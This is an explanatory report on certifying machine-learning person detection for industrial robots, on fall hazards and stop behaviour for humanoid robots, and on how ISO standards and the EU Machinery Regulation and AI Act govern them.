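If nobody can check the network against a full specification, the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count its failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The three million hours mentioned earlier for level d, at 95% confidence, are the length of test that a network exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour would have only a 5% chance of passing:

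e^(−T/1,000,000) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3,000,000 hours

| Level | Upper bound per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On each of 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 300 hours |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 114 years | 1,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3,000,000 | 342 years | 3,000 hours |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30,000,000 | 3,420 years | 30,000 hours |

A single failure during the test would raise the total for level d to about 4.7 million hours.

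In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli published a similar analysis of life-critical software. Both papers dealt with systems such as aircraft controls, where the limit may be one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, testing for that limit on one aircraft would take 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, without other evidence, a program that has run for T hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another T hours without failing.

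Level d is a thousand times less demanding than that aircraft limit, so a large fleet could complete the test. A thousand machines running day and night would take 125 days. But the result is valid only if the test conditions represent those in which customers will use the network. Testing in bright, tidy halls provides little evidence about how the network will perform in a dusty hall. The software also has to stay the same, because the test hours count only for the version that ran during them.

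Someone must also notice every failure, which is difficult because a worker whom the network misses may walk past unharmed. The manufacturer could keep using a laser scanner to stop the arm and run the network alongside it. Someone would then check the recording whenever the scanner detected something but the network detected no person. If passing vehicles triggered this check 20 times an hour, three million hours would produce 60 million recordings. At five seconds each, checking them would take about 83,000 hours.

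Hours of operation with nobody nearby are no evidence that the network detects people, so it may be better to count approaches. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that IEC 61508 also sets limits per use, instead of per hour, for low-demand functions. If one person approaches the arm each day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour corresponds to one miss in about 42,000 approaches. Testers could demonstrate this with 125,000 staged approaches and no misses, which would take 87 days at one per minute. If people approach the arm ten times an hour, however, testers would need 30 million staged approaches. These would also have to include crouching, carrying and stumbling in the same proportions as in real work.

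### Why errors per image are not errors per hour

Developers usually measure errors per image. In the Fraunhofer test, the network missed 1,897 of 7,532 people marked in the images, or about 25%. The researchers had deliberately included difficult cases, so this figure does not estimate the miss rate during an ordinary shift. Their target was level b, which is two levels below the default for a robot's protective stop.

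They then calculated how many consecutive images the system would need to combine. If the system has an independent 25.18% chance of missing the person in each image, its chance of missing them in all nine images is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is below 10⁻⁵, the limit for level b, so nine images appear to be enough.

The comparison mixes units, because 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per group of nine images and 10⁻⁵ is a limit per hour. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and someone is always in view. An hour then contains 4,000 separate groups of nine, and the expected number of complete misses is about 0.016, more than 1,600 times the limit. Even if someone were in view only 1% of the time, the rate would be 16 times the limit.

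Under the same assumptions, with someone always in view, combining 15 images would meet the limit. But 15 images take 1.5 seconds. In the earlier example of an arm moving at 1 m/s, every tenth of a second of reaction time added 0.26 m to the separation distance, so this delay would add 3.9 m.

The assumption of independence is an even bigger problem. Kurzidem and colleagues state that their calculation works only without systematic errors, but their own examples show that there are some. A worker who takes five seconds to tie a shoe appears in 50 almost identical images. If the network misses the worker in the first, it may well miss them in the other 49. If just one miss in a hundred came from a lasting situation like this, the chance of missing someone in all nine images would be about 0.25%, some 600 times higher than calculated.

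Working down from the hourly limit makes more sense. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an aircraft emergency braking system, using the system's safety objective to derive performance requirements for the component that detects No Entry signs. For the robot arm, an engineer could divide the permitted failures per hour by the number of approaches per hour to get the permitted number of misses per approach. Testers can then check performance against that limit using whole approaches instead of single images.

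### Two networks with the same weakness

A second switch on a gate makes dangerous failures much rarer. A second network could do the same, but it would help less if the two networks shared errors than if their errors were independent. If each network failed to detect a person in one of every 1,000 approaches and their errors were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million approaches. If they shared a tenth of their misses, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 approaches.

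Networks trained on similar data probably share many of their misses. Two networks trained mainly on pictures of upright people may both overlook someone lying on the floor, even if different companies developed them. Ordinary software has a similar problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 separate versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

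ISO 13849-1 assumes a figure of 2% for common cause failures in hardware, and there is no good reason to apply it to two networks. The designer would have to measure how often both networks miss the same person, and these shared misses may be too rare to measure without another very long test.

Making the channels different from one another helps more than adding channels. The three Fraunhofer cameras look from different angles, so a box that hides a worker from one camera may not hide them from another. The different angles do not help if the network fails to recognise someone in a fire protection suit from any of them. The researchers therefore added conventional motion detection, which does not depend on recognising a person.

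But motion detection cannot find a worker who has fainted and is lying still, and it also responds to vehicles. If motion alone could stop the arm, every passing vehicle would stop it and the network would serve no purpose. If the network could override the motion detector by classifying the moving object as a vehicle, safety would depend on the network again.

### Usage levels and technology classes

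ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI, offers a way to sort such cases. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sets out six *usage levels*. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A network stops the arm when it detects a person |
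| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A network checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A model drafts the program that stops the arm |
| B2 | Helps only during development, without automatic decisions by the function | A model drafts a diagnostic program that only informs maintenance staff |
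| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A gripping network drops more castings, so people open the gate more often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer counts boxes |

The second scale is the *technology class*. Developers can build and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. A single system can contain more than one class. The ordinary software libraries that a neural network runs on may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

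The camera is at usage level A1, so whether it can be used depends mainly on whether its network belongs in Class II or Class III. The report permits Class II at this level with "an appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to work out. The report has no solution for Class III. It also limits levels A1 to C to models that learn only during development, so the camera may not continue to learn in the factory.

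Two experts from the German accident insurers' research institute criticised this scheme while the report was still a draft. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, they object that the classes depend only on compliance with existing or future standards, not on features of the technology, although the report was written because standards for AI were lacking. They add that the usage levels ignore the risk from the machine. A network that stops a small robot arm and one that stops a heavy press would both be at A1.

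The boundary between levels C and D can also be hard to place. Flehmig and colleagues developed an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is refuelling, so that operators can act before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary. The shutdown runs on separate, conventional logic, and they put their system at level D. But ISO/IEC's example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which is the purpose of the forecasts. Level C seems a better fit, and it would require more evidence for the same software.

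### From guidance to requirements

IEC 61508 gives little guidance on using machine learning for protective functions. The 2010 edition of its software part mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. According to KAN, the standard contained no usable information on AI, and the revision under way at the time would not add any.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 should fill part of this gap because, unlike TR 5469, it will contain requirements. ISO/IEC plans for developers to use part 1 with the existing functional safety standards. BSI says the series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning and general considerations on security threats. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the comment period for the committee draft of part 3, which covers examples of application, closed in April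 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October 2026, so no manufacturer can claim compliance with a finished version.

The car industry is further ahead. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles and sets out a development cycle, which Kurzidem and colleagues adapted for their robot. They define safety requirements, specify and collect data, choose a model, evaluate it and look for ways to deal with its weaknesses, repeating the cycle until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. If the system cannot meet a requirement, the developers have to renegotiate that requirement with the stakeholders.

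The required performance level depends on the risk from the arm, so renegotiating it makes sense only if that risk changes. A weak test result is therefore no reason to lower the level, though making the arm slower might be.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 also considers AI that meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. The study examines laser-based object detection for automated vehicles, in which the software rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. This can prevent a car from braking for an object that does not exist. The robot, however, should stop when the network's uncertainty is high. And because the uncertainty measure is attached to each detection, it does not help if the network fails to detect a crouching worker.

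Another route is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building safety cases for machine-learned components. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In each stage, developers produce evidence and fit it into a template for the argument. For the camera, they would have to explain why a certain miss rate is low enough for this arm and why the test images represent this hall.

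A safety case makes assumptions visible, so an assessor can challenge the claim that nine images are independent, but it does not provide the missing evidence. The same is true of *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. The students followed ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1 and the automotive AI standard to build a network that decides who may enter a dangerous area. The network's best version was 97% accurate for a small group of people in one controlled setting. But accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly keeping a worker out and wrongly letting one in, although only the second error is dangerous.

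### Products with a certificate

At least one company has nevertheless obtained a certificate for a camera that stops machines. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that its NeuraSafe sensor had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and called it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. According to the Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník, the certifier was TÜV, a group of German testing organisations, and the sensor can slow a robot when someone enters an outer zone and stop it when they enter an inner one.

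SIL 1 corresponds to performance levels b and c, so the sensor would not meet level d, the default for a robot's protective stop. The announcement gives the standard and the level but no miss rate, test conditions or limits on what people may wear or carry. A buyer would need to know whether the assessor examined the network's ability to detect people or mainly examined the hardware and the development process.

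Certificates can be more specific. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), for a 3D ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, lists separate ratings for systematic failures and random hardware failures, as well as level d, Category 2 and a date for the next audit. For a neural network, the rating for systematic failures is the first to examine, because the network can fail to recognise a worker even when the hardware is working.

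Other certificates cover systems that assist a driver. The manufacturer LUIS reports that its AI camera received a certificate in March 2025 from the German accident insurer for the construction industry. The insurer applied two test principles, GS-BAU-70 and GS-BAU-71, which cover safety-related assistance systems and visual person detection. The current version of GS-BAU-71, from DGUV (2026), cites a standard for the pedestrian dummies used in car tests. Dummies make a test repeatable, but they cannot represent everything a person might do near an excavator. A certificate for assisting a driver is also weak evidence that a camera could protect people without a driver.

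### How far apart are the two sides?

*PROTECT*, a web page from Fraunhofer IKS, the same institute as Kurzidem and colleagues, describes a prototype's AI-based person detection as surpassing light barriers and improving efficiency. The institute's technical paper is more cautious, concluding that there is currently no straightforward way to make such a system safe, but that many small improvements should eventually satisfy the safety requirements.

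Michael Bearman takes the opposite view in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). Flehmig and colleagues are also sceptical. They argue that it may be impossible to guarantee that a trained system will work well in conditions it has not encountered, and they leave emergency shutdown to conventional logic.

Machine learning seems able to perform the protective function in some settings. In a hall with steady lighting, trained workers and a network that does not change, a manufacturer with a few hundred cameras could collect the 300,000 hours needed for level b in a couple of months. Level d is much harder, and none of the products and studies above demonstrates it for a network on its own. But if the arm were so light and slow that it could cause only a minor injury, the required level would drop from d to b, and the test would need a tenth of the hours.

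The network can also be useful when another device performs the protective function. The arm in the earlier examples needs 1.19 m of separation at 1 m/s but only about 0.61 m at 0.25 m/s. The network could slow the arm whenever a person or vehicle approaches, while a laser scanner enforces the separation distance for the arm's measured speed. The arm could then keep working slowly as a vehicle passes 0.8 m away. If the network missed a worker, the arm would still be moving at full speed when the worker came within 1.19 m, and the scanner would stop it.

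## What if a robot is not safe when it stops?

Nearly every safeguard described so far works by stopping the machine, usually by cutting power to its motors. Designers also make faults trigger a stop, so a broken wire or a lost connection leaves the arm standing still. Stopping is safe because bolts hold the arm to the floor and brakes hold its joints in place.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if someone cuts the power. Brakes do not solve this, because a robot with locked joints can topple like a shop mannequin. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, which presents the findings of a study group at the engineers' professional association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) warn that designers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable.

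### How hard does a humanoid fall?

Suppose a humanoid weighs 70 kg and is 1.7 m tall, with its centre of mass halfway up. This is slightly larger than the current average, which Prather and Keller put at 66 kg and 163 cm. If it topples like a plank, its centre of mass drops by 0.85 m and the fall releases:

E = m × g × h = 70 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 584 J

The contact limits for a collaborative arm allow far less energy. At the 280 N limit for a free hand, with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the tissue absorbs F²/(2k), or about 0.52 J.

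| Event | Energy | Compared with the permitted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted contact between a robot arm and a free hand | 0.52 J | 1 |
| The humanoid walks at 0.5 m/s | 8.8 J | 17 times |
| The humanoid walks at 1 m/s | 35 J | 67 times |
| Its head hits the shoulder of someone standing a metre away | 103 J | 200 times |
| It falls flat on the floor | 584 J | 1,100 times |

The comparison is rough because a person would not absorb all the energy. The robot's knees might fold, and the floor would take much of the impact. But even if only 5% of the energy from a full fall went into someone's hand, that would be 56 times the permitted amount.

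Limiting a humanoid's walking speed does little to reduce the danger from a fall. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027, and Beijing Daily reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. Slowing from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s removes 26 J of kinetic energy, but a fall still releases 584 J. Making the robot lighter or lowering its centre of mass would reduce the danger more.

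### When a false alarm is dangerous

With a robot arm, a false "open" signal from the gate switch does not count as a dangerous failure, because it only stops production. If the same signal cuts power to a 70 kg walking robot, the robot can fall on anyone beside it. The stop function's PFH does not measure this danger, and every extra monitor that can cut the power adds another possible cause of a fall.

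The American company Agility Robotics ran into this problem with its humanoid, Digit. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added an external safety controller to a robot that until then had only a remote emergency stop. If communication with the controller failed, the robot fell, which created a new risk. The company later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a *category 1 stop*. This keeps power on the motors while the machine comes to a controlled halt and only then removes it. (Stop categories are unrelated to the architecture categories in ISO 13849-1.)

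If a robot must keep its balance to stop safely, its balance control is part of the safety system. Prather and Keller argue that performance levels and safety integrity levels (SILs) are not enough to assess it. Both use a failure rate per hour, which suits a component such as a contactor, but a robot can fall on a wet floor when nothing has broken. They suggest borrowing from ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard for hazards that occur without a malfunction.

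An hourly target can still show how demanding the task is. Suppose that 1% of the time someone is close enough to be hit if the robot falls, and that every fall during that time hits them. To keep such accidents to at most one in a million hours, the robot could fall no more than once in 10,000 hours, or about once in 14 months of continuous operation.

### Ways to make a fall less dangerous

Prather and Keller propose a scale for how a robot responds to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column adds the main weakness of each response.

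| Level | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power immediately | The robot collapses |
| 1 | Applies brakes | It may topple in a locked pose |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | It may curl up on top of someone |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state | Sensors and planning must still work |
| 3-1 | Does the same on reserve power if the main supply fails | The reserve must work too |
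| 4 | Always moves so that a failure would endanger nobody | This may rule out many useful movements |

At level 4, for example, a robot might always lean slightly away from a nearby worker, so that it would fall away from them if it lost power. This is difficult when workers are on both sides.

The higher levels work better if the robot can predict a fall. One measure that the study group lists is the *capture point*, the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model with the centre of mass at height z, moving at speed v, the capture point is this far ahead of the centre of mass:

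d = v × √(z/g)

When z is 0.85 m, the square root is 0.29 seconds. If a push sets the robot moving at 1 m/s from a balanced position, the capture point starts 0.29 m from the standing foot. But the robot keeps tipping while it swings its leg, and if the step takes 0.3 seconds, the capture point will be about 0.81 m away when the other foot lands. A robot that can step only 0.6 m will not recover its balance with that step, so its controller should start preparing for a fall. A rigid robot of this size leaning by 5 degrees takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor, which leaves some time to fold its legs or turn away from a person.

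A *keep-out distance* is a simpler protection. The study group gives an example, which it does not propose as a requirement, of a zone around the robot whose radius equals the robot's height and which extends further in the direction of movement. If anyone approached this zone, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and stay almost still.

A robot that has to kneel before anyone reaches it needs a much larger separation distance. Suppose it walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs two seconds to halt and kneel. The separation formula used earlier for robot arms gives 4.76 m. Adding 1.7 m in case the robot falls on the way down makes 6.46 m, more than five times the 1.19 m for the arm. As with the arm, the person's approach accounts for most of the distance, so slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s would save only about half a metre. Kneeling faster would help more, provided the movement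 did not injure anyone.

Physical measures can help where such distances are impractical. The study group mentions soft contact surfaces, air bags and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. A gantry with a tether would keep the robot from falling even if the balance software failed completely, but the robot could walk only where the gantry reached.

An emergency stop button on the robot's body is also a problem, because someone has to approach an unstable machine to press it. Prather and Keller suggest that new forms of remote stop may be necessary. They also surveyed 50 people, and the most common view on appearance was that a human-like body makes people overestimate a robot's abilities. Some might therefore stand too close. The survey collected opinions, so it is weak evidence of what people would do beside a real robot.

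### A standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 will be the type-C standard for factory robots that balance actively. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* reproduces the original proposal, which describes a gap between three existing standards. ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

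ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether or not it looks human. This includes four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. A humanoid torso on a wide wheeled base might be outside the scope, and it could probably stop safely like any other vehicle.

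The study group reached a similar conclusion when it declined to define "humanoid" and recommended classifying all robots by features such as movement, behaviour and use. This makes sense for safety, because an engineer cannot tell from a robot's humanlike appearance what will happen when its battery fails.

The draft applies only where the public has no access or restricted access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that someone always steers remotely would need another standard. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A separate part 2 will cover integration into a workplace, which matters because the manufacturer cannot know whether a customer will use the robot beside a staircase or a crowded bench.

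ISO listed part 1 as a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a European version is also planned.

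It is difficult to decide how specific the requirements should be. Novanta reports that the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical solution. Prather and Keller complain that existing requirements are already too loose and, for instance, set no target success rate for detecting people near a collaborative robot. A standard could satisfy both by setting a measurable outcome, such as a limit on how often a robot may fall towards a test dummy after a push of a given strength. But this would require an agreed test, and in 2025 the study group found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids.

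China.com.cn reported the publication of the first international standard for legged robots in September 2026, and iXBT reports that it includes tests of performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The standard is probably ISO 18646-5, which was a final draft in June. A robot that climbs stairs well may fall less often, but the tests do not show how safely it falls.

### Robots in public places and on wheels

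ISO 13482 covers robots that work around the public. The 2014 edition requires designers to minimise the danger of overturning, but Prather and Keller note that it refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. Unlike a wheelchair, a walking robot lifts one of its supports off the ground at every step.

A new edition of ISO 13482, on service robots in general, was at the final draft stage in June 2026. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticizes the revision for covering hazards and risk assessment without setting limits or proposing test methods. TC 299 has a separate document on test methods for ISO 13482, so the lack of limits is more serious. Without them, a manufacturer could follow the procedure and still have to decide alone, for example, how hard a robot may fall near a child.

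ISO 26058-1, still a working draft in June 2026, will cover industrial mobile robots except those that actively balance, which ISO leaves to ISO 25785-1. Another TC 299 working group is drafting ISO 26264-1, on the quality, security and privacy of humanoid robot datasets. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, it will apply to training, validation and test data for all humanoids, including those on wheels. Good data could improve a learned balance controller, but the standard will not set a limit on falls.

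### Humanoids at work

Agility Robotics says it has put physical barriers around every humanoid it has deployed. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* describes one of them, a Digit that loads machine parts into an industrial washer at a Schaeffler plant in South Carolina. Barriers avoid most of the problems in this section, since a robot that falls inside a large enough fence doesn't hit anyone. But they also remove much of the reason for building a robot that can walk through spaces made for people.

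Agility unveiled the fifth version of its humanoid robot in September 2026, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls it a milestone for the industry. The robot is meant to share a space with people without barriers, keeping a safe distance and avoiding contact. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) explains that it watches for people and avoids them, stops, or lowers itself to a seated position. Lowering itself while the power is still on is a sensible solution for a robot that has no safe state to stop in. But the robot uses AI to detect people, so Agility also needs evidence that this learned protective function rarely misses anyone.

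Other companies have similar plans. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) predicts that humanoids will leave their cages within 18 months, which would be shortly before ISO 25785-1 is due.

There is little evidence about accidents. Agility Robotics refers to demonstrations in which robots accidentally bumped into or struck people, but it gives no details and has an interest in criticising competitors. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected his allegations. Official injury records often leave out the type of robot, so they are unlikely to show how often humanoids hurt people.

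### Machines that have to keep working

Other machines also become dangerous when they lose power. A crane could drop its load, so springs close the hoist's brake when the power fails. EU machinery law requires that loads do not fall freely even if the power supply fails completely. A humanoid could use the same principle only in a pose that is stable without power, such as sitting.

A lifting magnet is a closer comparison, because an electromagnet drops its load as soon as the current stops. Designers can add a standby battery that holds the load long enough for people to move away and the operator to lower it. Level 3-1 on the study group's scale is based on this idea. A humanoid would need reserve power only for the few seconds it takes to kneel. Assuming it draws 1 kW for three seconds, it would use 3,000 J, a tiny fraction of what its main battery holds.

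An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its essential functions must survive failures. An airliner must be able to continue its take-off if one engine fails after it is too late to stop safely on the runway. Critical flight controls have several channels, which require more equipment than a protective stop does. The controller can stop the arm when two gate switches disagree without identifying the faulty one, but if two balance sensors disagree, the humanoid needs a third sensor or some other way to identify which is wrong.

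Most factory humanoids need this ability only until they are safely on the ground. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to do things like help an elderly person out of bed. A robot holding someone cannot just kneel or fall away from them. It would have to keep its balance and grip through a fault until it had put the person down.

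## How do voluntary standards gain legal force?

Companies are free to ignore ISO's standards, and ISO cannot fine a manufacturer or take a robot off the market. The standards gain force when a government gives companies a reason to follow them. The European Union gives that reason mainly to manufacturers, before a machine goes on sale, while the United States gives it mainly to the employers who use the machine.

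### How the European system works

EU machinery law sets *essential health and safety requirements*, which describe what a machine must achieve but mostly leave the method open. For example, a manufacturer must design moving parts to prevent injury from contact, or fit guards or protective devices where a risk remains, but the law doesn't specify fence heights or stopping distances.

*Harmonised standards* supply such details. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and the two bodies often adopt an international text. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), 49% of the roughly 800 harmonised machinery standards come from ISO or the IEC. If the Commission finds that a standard meets the law's objectives, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A machine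 that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

In practice, the presumption means that an inspector who doubts a robot cell that follows a cited standard has to show what is wrong with it, while a manufacturer that chose its own solution has to show that the solution is safe enough.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a robot standard that omits welding smoke gives no presumption about smoke. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC are introducing a template that requires the annex to list every legal requirement, which should make gaps easier to find.

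The manufacturer then assesses the machine, prepares technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking. For a robot cell, the integrator does this. The robot arm's manufacturer signs only a declaration of incorporation, because an arm alone is an incomplete machine.

For some machines, a *notified body* must take part in the assessment. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. Annex I of the new Machinery Regulation lists these machines in two parts.

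| Kind of machine | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | A robot cell with conventional safety controls | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B | A press brake that workers load by hand | The manufacturer, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Part A | A lift for servicing cars | Always a notified body |

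EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists annexes that include three procedures involving a notified body. The notified body can examine one specimen of a type, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or verify a single machine. If it examines a type, the manufacturer must ensure that later machines match it and tell the notified body about changes that could affect safety. Type examination therefore suits a product whose design seldom changes, such as a car lift, better than a neural network with a new version every month.

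National *market surveillance* authorities check products after they go on sale and can have dangerous ones withdrawn or recalled. But the Commission describes these authorities as under-resourced, so the risk assessments for most machines may never be examined by anyone outside the company.

### The robot standard's route into law

ISO published the new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, 14 years after the previous one. The Commission cited it on 7 September 2026, 19 months later. During those months, a manufacturer could get a presumption of conformity from the 2011 edition but not from the new one.

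The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cites ISO 10218 under the old Machinery Directive, but repeals the whole list of citations 135 days later, on 20 January 2027, when the new Regulation replaces the directive. From then on, ISO 10218 gives a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has cited it again under the Regulation.

The Commission has been preparing for this by having experts compare about 670 existing standards with the new requirements. Where standards fall short, particularly on AI, it plans to cite them with restrictions. A robot standard might then give a presumption of conformity for the separation distance between a person and a robot arm, but not for the behaviour of the neural network that moves the arm.

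### What the Machinery Regulation requires of machine learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions reports that a correction moved the date from 14 January. Several organisations asked for a delay to the new requirements on protection against tampering, but in April 2026 the Commission did not expect one.

The Regulation has requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them when selling the machine. The control system must also meet three conditions:

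- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

A separate safety controller can enforce the movement space, as with the warehouse robot. The "defined task" is harder to enforce. A robot that hands someone a knife blade-first is performing its task inside its movement space, so this condition alone would not rule out the danger.

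The Regulation also requires a notified body to assess some machine-learning systems. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the six categories in Part A of Annex I, for which third-party assessment is compulsory. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in, though the notified body then assesses only those systems.

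A neural network that only moves an arm does not fall under Part A on this ground, as long as a conventional scanner protects people. A network that detects people and stops the arm might, depending on what "self-evolving" means. The term suggests a system that keeps learning after it is sold, and most networks for safety functions stop learning before then. But the phrase "machine learning approaches" could cover any trained network.

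The Regulation's reasons for putting products in Part A favour the broader reading. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in risk assessment methods, and both apply to a network that no longer changes. An expert group with a subgroup on AI is writing a guide to the Regulation, but the guide will not be binding. In the meantime, a manufacturer of a person-detecting camera would be wise to go to a notified body.

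Without a harmonised standard to assess the camera against, the notified body would have to judge for itself whether the test images, miss rates and limits on use are good enough. Two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same camera, much as practitioners did when they estimated the same risks.

### Why AI requirements are moving into machinery law

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, which puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include certain AI systems in products that already have their own safety laws. Annex I of the AI Act lists those laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the high-risk requirements apply directly. For those in Section B, they reach manufacturers through the product's own law. (This Annex I is separate from the list of machines in the Machinery Regulation.)

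*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. Either body can block them.

| Date | Rules for AI that performs a safety function in a machine |
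|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Old Machinery Directive, with no requirements specific to AI |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, with its requirements for self-evolving behaviour and third-party assessment |
| By 2 August 2028 | Additional requirements from the delegated acts |

The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Incident reports could be especially useful, since existing accident records rarely identify even the model of robot.

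Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those that the Commission cites under the AI Act. Following these standards will give a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI. However, manufacturers can benefit only once the Commission has cited such standards, and delays in producing them were one reason the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

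The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient does not perform a safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose malfunction endangers people, so a provider cannot avoid it just by calling such a component a productivity tool.

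### Who wanted the change?

Industry lobbied for the end of what DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) calls "double conformity assessment". The trade association had led a joint letter from more than 50 industry associations. Its paper welcomes the change and claims that a typical small or medium-sized company will save up to €600,000 in the first year.

The figure probably overestimates unavoidable duplication. The AI Act already let manufacturers include its requirements in their existing risk and quality management, and required them to use the assessment procedure in the law covering their product. The Omnibus says only that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". Still, reading two laws and following two sets of guidance costs money, and a small machine builder may have nobody who knows both.

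techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that Parliament wanted to move every product law in Section A, but the Council resisted. Talks collapsed over this on 28 April 2026, and the compromise nine days later moved only machinery. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, includes employers and trade unions among its members. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the machinery amendment as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

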